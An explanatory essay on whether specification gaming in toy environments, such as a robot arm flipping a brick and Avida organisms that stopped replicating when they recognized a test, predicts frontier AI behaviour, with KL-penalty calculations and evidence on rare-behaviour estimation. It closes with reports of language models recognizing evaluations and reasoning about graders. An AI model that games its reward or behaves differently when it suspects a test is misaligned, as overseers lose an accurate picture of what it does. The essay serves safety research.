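# Do surprises in toy environments predict how frontier AI systems behave?

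## The two positions and what "predict" can mean

In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to flip the brick upside down, which raised that face without stacking the brick. This is usually called specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues include the case in their collection of about 60 examples and describe it in *Specification gaming* (2020).

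Researchers have many stories like this, including one about a boat that circles a harbor and never finishes its race, and another about digital organisms that evolved ways around their experimenters' tests. We may be able to infer very little from them about how a large language model will behave. The arm had never processed a description of stacking, while a language model has processed more human writing about stacking (and about cheating) than any person could read. But the flipped brick might also reflect a general tendency of systems that learn from a score, in which case it is relevant to frontier systems, the most capable general AI models of their time.

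### How toy agents and language models learn

A toy environment is a small simulated world, such as a grid, a video game or a physics simulator, with few variables and a fixed scoring rule. Some researchers build them to provoke unwanted behavior. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of environments for studying problems including whether people can safely interrupt an agent and what it does when its supervisor is absent.

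An agent in such a world is usually controlled by a neural network whose weights start as random numbers, so its first actions are random too. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program returns one number, the reward, after each trial, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. This may run for millions of trials. Evolutionary methods achieve a similar result by copying the best scorers in a population, with small random changes, and discarding the rest. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or search favors high scorers over whatever the system would otherwise do. Neither procedure gives the agent information about what a person would find normal, and the designer can convey what they want only through the score and the layout of the simulator.

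A frontier system goes through more stages of training. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of human text. By the end, it can continue almost any document as a person plausibly might, so it assigns probabilities to different behaviors. Given a computer program that fails a test, it will probably try to repair the program, much less often delete the test, and almost never produce a page of random characters. These probabilities, before any reward, are the human prior. Developers then train the network on examples of instructions carried out well, and then apply RL. The reward may come from human raters, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

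So toy agents and frontier systems both end up chasing a reward, and in both cases the reward is a stand-in for something else. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, distinguish the proxy reward, which the system trains on, from the true reward, which measures what the designer wanted. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the average proxy and true reward that a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) earns. Then the proxy is unhackable if, for every pair of policies π and π′ open to the agent,

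J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π).

A single pair that breaks the rule makes the proxy hackable, and one is easy to construct for the Lego task. Suppose both bricks have height h, and a half-trained arm stacks them properly in one trial out of ten and otherwise leaves the red brick on the table. The red brick's bottom face is at height h in a tenth of the trials and at zero in the rest, so the average proxy reward is 0.1h. If a proper stack is worth 1 to the designer, the average true reward is 0.1. An arm that flips the red brick every time puts its bottom face at height h in every trial, which raises the proxy reward tenfold and reduces the true reward to zero. Specification gaming is also called reward hacking when the score is a training reward, as it is here.

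### Two expectations about capable systems

Krakovna and colleagues conclude from their collection that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good RL algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one. A poorer algorithm would miss that solution and stay closer to what the designer had in mind. According to this capability argument, more capable systems can find more strategies that their designers didn't foresee, so writing down the right objective matters more as algorithms improve. Testing weak systems and trusting people to recognize bad behavior when they see it does not address this problem.

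Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, extend it to open-ended search, which keeps producing new and varied solutions without a single fixed target. The designer of such a search has even less control. The search selects for something other than what the designer hopes for, and the resulting agents may pursue something else again. Their example is biological evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who have sexual desires and use birth control. They allow that the starting conditions may be so far from the eventual products that prediction is intractable, but also that open-ended search may have higher-level regularities that people could learn to predict and exploit.

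The opposing position is the human-data argument, according to which a system with a human prior will mostly do things that people recognize. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a version of it in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (reviewed in Kahn, 2026). He writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from their training on human text (quoted in *Metaphor & Illusion Dashboard*, 2026). In his account, later training selects one or more of these "personas" and does not necessarily leave the model to work out means, such as seeking power, purely from its ends. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a related case for agents whose goals and plans are in ordinary language.

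If that is right, strategies as alien as the flipped brick should be rare in language models, and their behavior should be fairly legible, meaning that a person can tell from a model's words or actions what it is doing and why. The behavior won't necessarily be good, because a model that learns from people also learns how people cheat.

The capability argument is about what optimization pressure can reach, and the human-data argument is about where the search begins, so both could be true of the same model. They lead to different predictions for a system that has a strong human prior and then goes through a great deal of RL. Anyone who thinks RL will leave such a system close to where it started will discount the toy results, while anyone who thinks RL will move it as far as doing so increases reward will take them seriously.

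### Four things a toy result might predict

Medical researchers have argued for decades about what it takes for an animal experiment to predict anything about humans. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* sets a very strict standard, under which a claim of prediction assumes that animal and human share identical causal properties. That assumption may hold only approximately and in a few cases. By this standard, no toy environment predicts anything about a language model. At least four weaker claims can still be useful: that a kind of failure will occur at all, that it will take a certain form, that it will happen at a certain rate, and that it will appear at a certain level of capability.

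A prediction of occurrence is the easiest to get right. A language model that scored well on an imperfect reward while failing at the intended task would support the prediction, if the training record pointed to the reward as the cause. Capable models that trained for a long time on a reward with a known loophole and did not exploit it would be evidence against it. Toy results deserve more credit when they predict a failure that ordinary experience of people would not have suggested. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student copying another's homework, and anyone who has taught a class could have predicted that kind of failure without a simulator.

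The form of a failure is harder to predict, because a language model cannot literally repeat what a toy agent did, such as flipping a brick. A prediction has to describe the failure more abstractly, and its success depends heavily on the description chosen. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, a review for biologists, discusses an influential theory that analogies are better based on relations than on isolated features. In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated hand trained with human feedback to grasp objects learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator into thinking that it had a grip. The relation here is that the hand won approval by exploiting what the evaluator could not see. A chatbot has no hand or camera, but the relation has an obvious counterpart in an answer that looks right to a rater who cannot check it.

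Someone who wrote that counterpart down before examining any language model made a real prediction. A match found afterwards is weak evidence, because a person who starts from a misbehaving model and searches 60 anecdotes will nearly always find one. Failures that fit no toy pattern, such as habits a model picked up from human text, would be evidence against using toy environments to predict what form failures take.

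The collection can't be used to estimate rates, because it lists failures without counting the runs that went as planned. Also, by the end of training a toy agent often does much the same thing in every trial, while a language model's behavior varies with the wording of the request and with chance. It may also vary with evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, so that the rate in a test differs from the rate in ordinary use. We therefore shouldn't expect a percentage measured in a gridworld to carry over to a chatbot. But an ordering might carry over, so that if one reward scheme provokes more gaming than another in small agents, it also does so in large models. If the ordering in large models bore no relation to the ordering in small agents, that would be good evidence that toy rates are useless for predicting rates in large models.

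The boldest claim in the capability argument is about onset, the point at which a behavior appears as capability rises. If a stronger algorithm finds a solution that a weaker one misses, that point lies somewhere between them. The change may sometimes be a phase transition, which here means a sudden change in the kind of strategy a system uses as its capability rises, with a sharp fall in true reward. A forecaster could support this claim by naming a capability level in advance and then observing the drop near it. A gradual increase in gaming would be evidence against a phase transition, and gaming that appears in weak models but fades in strong ones would be evidence against the capability argument itself. A fair test is hard to set up because a gridworld agent and a language model share no obvious scale of capability.

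### Whether findings survive a change in kind

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, has given the best-known reasons for optimism that current findings will hold for future systems. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), he adopts the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that a change in quantity can produce a difference in kind, which means current trends can mislead. But he also holds that empirical findings often generalize across such changes, as he recalls in *Appendix*, a companion piece on other sciences.

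One of his cases is adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers discovered them in 2013, a year after AlexNet, the image classifier that arguably opened the modern period of deep learning. Networks have since gained large-scale pretraining and the ability to learn a task from a few examples. As far as he knew, every neural network still had the weakness, and the main remedy for all of them was training on adversarial examples, which only partly fixed it.

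Data efficiency has a similar history. Starting around 2016, papers reported that pretrained networks needed less new data to learn a task, and that more and better pretraining data reduced the need further. Extrapolating this trend implied that a model would eventually learn from a few examples, and later models did.

In unfamiliar situations, he expects networks to score about 8 on a scale from 0 (random behavior) to 10 (exactly what the designers intended). A network that has only seen American photographs may mishandle a French street sign, but mostly by ignoring the text or treating the sign as the American one it resembles. It chooses from a small set of plausible generalizations. This supports the human-data argument more than the case for toy environments, because it implies that strange solutions are rare wherever a network is already proficient.

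His example from biology is the phage group, whose members helped found molecular biology. They studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, at a time when some colleagues thought viruses were too simple to be very informative. Their discoveries included restriction enzymes, which genetic engineering later relied on. Much of what biologists learned from viruses and bacteria also turned out to be true of humans.

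A reader objected in a comment that the phage group already knew a lot about humans and was looking in bacteria for mechanisms that humans share. The reader contrasted this with alien scientists, whose own biology is quite different, trying to infer what Earth's intelligent inhabitants are like by studying only *E. coli*. They might conclude that we reproduce by splitting in two, or that we perceive the world mainly through chemical gradients.

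That seems right about systems nobody has built yet. It has less force for the language models of 2026, which researchers can examine directly and compare with the toy results. The examples also have another limit. In those from machine learning, both the original network and the larger one learned from human-made data. None begins with an agent that started from random weights and learned to raise its score in a simulator. With adversarial examples, a weakness and a partial cure for it carried over, which is evidence about whether a problem occurs but tells us little about how often it occurs or when it first appears.

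Steinhardt acknowledges that the question is open. Findings generalize well in physics and poorly in economics, and he places machine learning nearer to physics and biology because experiments on networks are quick and easy to control. As a test, he proposed seeing whether the science of machine learning would, within five years, uncover robust phenomena that survive repeated phase transitions. His series dates from early 2022, so the five years are nearly up.

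The alien scientists face what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that to know a model resembles its target in the ways that matter, one must already know how the target works, which makes the model superfluous. Steel proposes comparing the two only at the stages of the process where they are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, a group of toxic compounds, cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers may not run the experiment on people, so they compared how the three species break the compounds down. Mice detoxify them very effectively at a late stage of metabolism, whereas rats and humans do not, so rats were the better guide to the effects on humans.

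The method can fail. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe how doctors reasoned that drugs that suppress extra heartbeats would prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those given one of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, against 1.2% of those on placebo. Every step in the reasoning had looked sound, but the drugs set off a mechanism that nobody had suspected.

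With that caution, Steel's method suggests where to look for differences between the two systems. A language model's training, like the robot arm's, can involve a flawed score, a search and a shortcut that scores higher than doing the task. A significant difference is most likely to arise earlier, in what each system tries before the reward has any effect. An arm with random weights presumably tips a brick over by accident long before it stacks one. What a language model tries first depends on the prior it learned from human text, and a reward can only strengthen behavior that the model produces at some point.

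## What a starting point in human data does to a search: a calculation

A strategy's initial probability affects both whether training ever produces it and how hard it then is to make it common enough for a user to notice. The two effects are calculated differently, and a prior learned from human data matters much more for the first.

### The penalty for moving away

When developers train a language model with RL, they often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version they started with, called the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. To estimate it, developers sample many outputs from the trained model, divide each output's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The KL is zero if nothing has changed. If the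 trained model always gives an answer that the reference model gave once in a thousand tries, the KL is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

Write π₀(x) for the probability of output x under the reference model, π(x) for its probability under the trained model, and r(x) for its reward. Training with the penalty tries to maximize

average of r(x) under π − β · KL(π, π₀),

where β is the price of one unit of KL in units of reward. A small β means strong optimization pressure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

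π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, each output keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out a version of it. Written in full, the objective is the sum over all outputs of π(x) · [r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x))]. Since r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which gives −β times the sum of π(x) · ln[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]. The denominator is Z · π\*(x), so the whole expression equals

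β ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* is the best policy.

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, regardless of the prior. They point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

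### One strategy, three starting points

Suppose a toy agent chooses at random among 4 moves for 10 steps. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so it hits any given one about once in a million tries. Suppose also that one sequence exploits a loophole and earns 1 more than all the others, which earn the same as each other. If the loophole has prior probability p, its share of the best policy is

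p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

At β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000, which is too small to make up for a prior of one in a million, so the loophole ends up in about 2% of attempts. Halving β squares the factor, to about 485 million, and the loophole ends up in 99.8% of attempts.

Now suppose a language model faces the same loophole. If people hardly ever think of the trick, its prior could be far lower, say one in a billion. If human text describes the trick, as it now describes many of the toy surprises, the prior could be one in a thousand. These values are illustrative.

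| Prior probability of the strategy | Chance of meeting it in a million attempts | Final share at β = 0.1 | Final share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand (human text describes it) | practically 100% | 95.7% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million (the random agent) | 63% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a billion (the human prior disfavors it) | 0.1% | 0.002% | 33% |

The second column is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n attempts, with p held fixed.

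The penalty depends on the logarithm of the prior. Always using the one-in-a-million strategy gives a KL divergence of 13.8, and always using the one-in-a-billion strategy gives 20.7, so making a strategy a thousand times rarer raises the penalty by only half. The value of β at which the strategy accounts for half of all attempts falls only from 0.072 to 0.048. But the chance of finding it in a million attempts falls by a factor of more than 600. A human prior therefore gives considerable protection against strategies that training has to find by chance, but rather little once training has found them.

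The prior can also change which of two loopholes is more common. Suppose a second loophole earns 1.2 instead of 1, but people write only about the first, so the first has a prior of one in a thousand and the second one in a billion. At β = 0.1, the familiar loophole is about 135,000 times as common as the better one. At β = 0.01, the better one is about 485 times as common as the familiar one. A random agent for which both were equally rare would favor the better loophole at every β. Someone who watched the language model under weak optimization might well conclude that it cheats only in ways people do, and be wrong about the same model under strong optimization.

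Starting from human data can therefore delay a discovery, speed it up or change the order of discoveries, but it can't rule out any strategy, because a language model gives every string of words some probability, however small.

### Where the calculation is too simple

The formula describes the result of perfect optimization, but real training learns only from the attempts it samples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this in a controlled setting where the model's prior and the evidence against it are known. A run learned a new action only after enough groups of attempts had included a success with that action. Researchers could compute the necessary number of groups before training, and it held across learning rates, optimizers and model sizes. By this standard, the table's second column is too generous, because one success in a million attempts would probably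 not be enough.

The column is too strict in another respect, because the prior changes during training. Suppose a trick has three parts, each with a probability of one in a thousand, so the whole trick has a prior of one in a billion. If only the complete trick earns a reward, a million attempts will almost certainly miss it. But each part will turn up about a thousand times in those attempts, and if each earns a small reward, training can assemble the trick one part at a time. How much a human prior protects against a strategy therefore depends partly on whether the strategy's parts earn rewards on their own.

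A strategy that is very rare in short answers may be fairly common in a day of autonomous work, because each step gives the agent another chance to start it. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a trick at each, it will start the trick in about one task in a thousand.

Many recipes for training reasoning also weaken the penalty or drop it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six RL algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They left the penalty out, as two earlier recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero, had done, to avoid constraining what the model learns. They also tried a coefficient of 0.001. Taken at face value, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that gives a factor of exp(1,000), which has more than 400 digits and would outweigh every prior in the table.

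Even without the penalty, training can keep a model close to where it started. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL, and that PPO, a standard RL algorithm, already has a term that limits each step. Training that samples from the current model also tends to stay near the original without any penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Of the many policies that solved a new task, RL converged to ones close in KL to the original model, while fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far away.

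### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

The starting model can also serve as the standard for deciding whether a system has hacked its reward. The definition from Skalse and colleagues compares all pairs of policies, which makes nearly every realistic proxy hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin instead with a base policy, such as a model before RL or a simulation of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

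J_true(π) < J_true(π_base).

In one of their examples, autonomous cars help regulate simulated traffic. The designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed, which is correlated with short commutes when the cars drive like humans. When the cars are trained to maximize the reward, they learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the designer could not have predicted it from the correlation.

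The choice of base policy matters when comparing language models with toy agents. An arm with random weights almost never stacks a brick, so if it learns to flip the brick instead, it stacks almost no worse than it did at the start, and by this definition it has hardly hacked its reward. A language model is already useful before RL begins, so its performance can fall much further.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a glucose-monitoring simulator, a tomato-watering gridworld, and the training of a language model on a learned reward. In all five, optimizing the proxy with no penalty pushed the true reward below the base policy's. It fell from 5.9 to 2.4 in the gridworld and from 16.4 to 9.2 in the language model. With a well-chosen KL penalty on actions, the scores were 6.3 and 16.8. The three scores fall in the same order in both settings,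 which is evidence that an ordering can carry over from a toy environment to a language model. But the ordering is coarse, and the language-model test used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.

The same penalty brought no real improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators. On a long task, a small change in the probability of each action can lead to very different situations. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences from the base policy in the situations reached worked better. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

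They also recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratios (minus one) instead of their logarithms. In the worked example, the chi-squared divergence is about a million for always using the one-in-a-million strategy and about a billion for always using the one-in-a-billion strategy, compared with 13.8 and 20.7 for KL. Their penalty uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is about 1,000 and 32,000 in these cases. With such a penalty, a strategy's rarity in human data would matter much more after training had found it. In their language-model test, the gain over KL was small, 16.9 against 16.8.

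### How far RL has moved language models

To test whether RL teaches models anything new, researchers have mainly given the original model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On the two competition problems where Yue and colleagues checked, the original models were also fairly likely to give the trained models' answers.

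*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. It isolates 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered wrongly before RL and correctly afterwards. Before RL, the model had solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that questions solved only before RL outnumbered those solved only after it, within the number of attempts they allowed.

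These results support the human-data argument, but only for strategies that were not very rare before RL. A strategy that appears within 64 attempts, or even within the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues sometimes used, belongs near the top row of the table. An experiment of this size can't distinguish a prior of one in a million from zero. The results therefore show that RL mostly amplified common strategies in these runs, but not what longer training would do with rare ones. The studies also counted correct solutions and did not measure rates of gaming before and after RL.

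In other experiments, RL has taken models further from their starting point. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of synthetic puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model never fully solved in 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages, it solved all of them. If the original model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times in a row, which is still compatible with a success rate of about one in 4,000. It may therefore have been able to produce the solutions with low probability, but RL raised that probability from below what the experiment could detect to near certainty.

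*KARL* (2026) reports a comparable gain for an agent that answers questions by searching for information. After three rounds of RL, it did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. Beating sixteen attempts is a weak test, but the result points the opposite way from that of Yue and colleagues, who had themselves suggested that RL with many rounds of interaction might extend a model's abilities beyond those of the original. As frontier systems do more of this kind of work, results from single-answer mathematics become a weaker guide to them.

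The distance is hard to interpret because a model could start using a rare trick while its average difference from the original per word remained tiny. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares models word by word on difficult mathematics problems and finds that those trained with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, stay close to the original at most positions, but this doesn't rule out such a trick. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that the KL for a whole response is the sum of the expected KLs at each position, so one unlikely decision, followed by a thousand words that the original model would also have written after it, adds to the sum only once.

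Researchers also disagree about how well KL predicts side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it largely determined how much of its other skills a model forgot, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the fit as R² = 0.96. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and datasets, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27.

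### Estimating rare behavior before it appears

If the prior matters this much, it would be useful to measure it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled five models with safety training 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74% of them. Low but nonzero probabilities of a harmful answer were therefore common in models that looked safe on a first try.

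Sampling this much takes a lot of compute, so they also built a modified version of each model that misbehaves more often. They sampled from that version and weighted each response by how probable it was under the real model. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A strategy's prior therefore depends on the prompt, and a different prompt could move the strategy from the bottom row of the table to the top.

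The probability of rarer behavior is even harder to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small models. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger a given output often found none and estimated its probability as zero. An alternative that used the network's internal activations avoided these zeros but tended to overestimate the probability.

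Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated instead. For each query in a small test set, they measured the probability p that the model's response showed a certain behavior, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

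which is the table's second column with a different probability for each attempt. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues converted each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the upper end of this plot should be close to a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of queries.

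When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. But they extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that the test queries came from the same distribution as those in deployment.

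Even with that assumption, the forecast can fail badly. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that the small test set may miss a rare kind of input that appears in deployment, so the line describes only the other kinds. A better forecaster can't help if the common inputs tell us little about the rare ones. They propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures follow the line, and in a gridworld with rare traps this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14.

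Each of these methods estimates the probability of a behavior that someone has already specified, either as a particular output or through a judge that recognizes harm. A researcher would have to think of flipping the brick before they could measure its prior probability.

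## Anecdotes from digital evolution, and organisms that behaved differently when tested

Unexpected behavior is hard to collect on purpose, but researchers in digital evolution, who evolve programs or simulated bodies inside a computer, have swapped stories about it for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects these stories, and a journal version appeared in *Artificial Life* in 2020.

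The idea came from lab meetings at Michigan State University, where people presenting an experiment often mentioned odd things that had happened during setup. Jeff Clune, who was a doctoral student there, told Software Engineering Daily (2018) that such stories rarely reached journals because they were one-off nuisances. Researchers told them over beers instead, and nobody checked the details. So Clune, Joel Lehman and Dusan Misevic asked the field's mailing lists for first-hand accounts. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors.

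They sorted the anecdotes into four groups:

- Misspecified fitness functions: the experimenter's score (the fitness function, which does the job of a reward) favored something other than what the experimenter wanted.
- Unintended debugging: the search exploited a fault in the software or hardware. One tic-tac-toe player won by choosing a square so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.
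- Exceeded expectations: the solution was legitimate but better than anyone had thought possible. A six-legged robot walked without its feet touching the ground, by turning over and using its elbows.
- Convergence with biology: the digital organisms came to resemble living ones, like the parasites that reproduced by running their neighbors' copying code.

Only the first two groups are close to specification gaming, and they contain 11 of the collection's 27 titled entries. The proportion may be higher in practice, since Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the intended target and the actual one is probably the most common surprise in their field.

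They conclude that surprise is normal in digital evolution and may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. They advise practitioners to distrust their fitness functions, look for exploits as an adversary would, and watch what a simulated solution does as well as reading its score. They also note that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although a new simulation can still surprise them. If so, surprise depends partly on the observer and should become somewhat less common as researchers gain experience.

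### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. He scored each one on its average ground speed over a ten-second life, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which converted their height into speed. Some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims prevented this by giving each creature time to settle before rewarding motion.

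Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some motionless towers, whose center of gravity was high to begin with. He then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold. When he looked at the creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot, the lowest block, off the ground and fell headfirst, which swung the foot up into the air.

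The flipped Lego brick is almost the same exploit as Krcah's pole. Both designers rewarded the height of a part that starts at the bottom, and both searches turned the whole object upside down. Krcah's work dates from 2008 and the robot arm's from 2017, so someone who knew about the pole could have predicted both the exploit and the form it took. That would have been a fairly impressive prediction because the search methods and bodies were different, although both systems began without human data.

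### Organisms that stopped replicating in the test

The second story comes from Avida, a platform for studying evolution in self-replicating programs. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that each organism is a list of simple instructions, which it must copy one at a time to reproduce. Researchers can reward an organism for performing a computational task, such as adding two numbers, by giving it extra processor time, which makes it replicate faster.

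Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. Organisms that got better at tasks would confuse the results, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

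Replication rates held steady at first and then started to rise. Ofria eventually realized he was giving every mutant the same inputs in the test. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The system recorded no improvement and let them stay in the population, where they received different inputs and replicated faster than their parents.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones, so the organisms could no longer recognize the test. This helped, but the rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only part of the time. As a simplified example, suppose an organism performs a task with probability q each time it runs. It passes the test with probability 1 − q and later gets the bonus a fraction q of the time. The product, q(1 − q), is highest when q is one half. Such an organism can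 pass a test that looks exactly like ordinary conditions because it doesn't need to distinguish between them.

Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring the organisms outside the test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Clune told Software Engineering Daily that this was the story that launched the collection. He described the offspring as realizing that a good result would get them killed and deciding to play stupid. But the ancestral organism in one Avida experiment in the collection had only 50 instructions, and a program of about that size has no concept of a test. The behavior required only a mutation that made replication depend on the input, and a filter that removed fast organisms without such a mutation.

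### Language models that recognize tests

A language model can recognize a test because it has read about tests, and no Avida organism could read. Human text contains many exams, benchmarks and descriptions of how researchers evaluate AI. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) traces the first anecdotal report of a model suspecting a test to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. During a retrieval task, the model speculated that someone had inserted material "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

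Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, later found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), the model's rate of stated awareness that it was being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this kind of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one RL run. These percentages come from different tests, so only the direction of change is comparable.

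*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that metagaming reasoning, in which a model considers the test or grader behind its task, became more common over successive training checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The paper also measures how often a model recognizes that a prompt is testing its preferences and then chooses against what the grader is said to want. This was rare in the o3 checkpoints and much more common in the later GPT-5.5, though only when the relevant text was in the user's prompt. Yet GPT-5.5 did no more metagaming reasoning than a late o3 checkpoint. How often a model reasons aloud about tests may therefore be a poor guide to how often it acts on the knowledge that it is being tested.

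Li and colleagues measured models' ability to recognize tests separately from their tendency to mention them. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each of 12 models which kind each transcript was. Since a model's answer can depend on how the question is worded, the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. A transcript's score was the share of those questions to which the model answered "evaluation".

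They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found values up to 0.83 overall on an earlier benchmark, and up to 0.95 for agents working on longer tasks.

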